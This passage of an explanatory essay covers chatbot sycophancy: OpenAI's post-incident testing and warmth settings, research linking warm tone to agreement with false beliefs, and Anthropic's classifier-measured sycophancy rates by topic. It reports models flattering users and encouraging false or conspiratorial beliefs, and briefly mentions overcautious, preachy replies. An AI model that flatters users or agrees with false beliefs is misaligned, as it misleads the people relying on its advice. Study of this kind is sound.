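After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users in trials liked it. Its 2026 documents put more emphasis on choice. OpenAI reports that feedback from GPT-4o's defenders shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. If these settings change only the tone, people who missed GPT-4o's warmth can have it without more flattery. That may be hard, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to sound warm also agreed more often with false beliefs. OpenAI's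 announcement gives no figures on whether the warmer settings have this effect.

User approval still influences how chatbots are designed. OpenAI writes in its 2026 release notes that the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflect user feedback. Such feedback can lead to changes other than more flattery, because users also complain about preachy and overcautious replies.

In a 2026 report quoted by Willison, Anthropic measured Claude's sycophancy with an AI classifier rather than by user satisfaction. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Users seldom get a clear answer to such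 questions, so they have little chance to discover that the chatbot was wrong to agree with them.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but says this is not enough, because users also hand decisions over to Claude when it doesn't flatter them. Anthropic's safeguards mostly check single exchanges, and the company suggests also looking for patterns that build up over time.

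Sharma and colleagues propose training models on how users fare in the long run as well as on how they feel immediately. For the host, this could mean asking her a month later whether the advice had helped, when she would know how her brother had taken it, as she did not on the evening of the quarrel. But a delay helps only if users find out what happened. The Claude users who had come to believe in conspiracies still approved of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs, and they might well give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.
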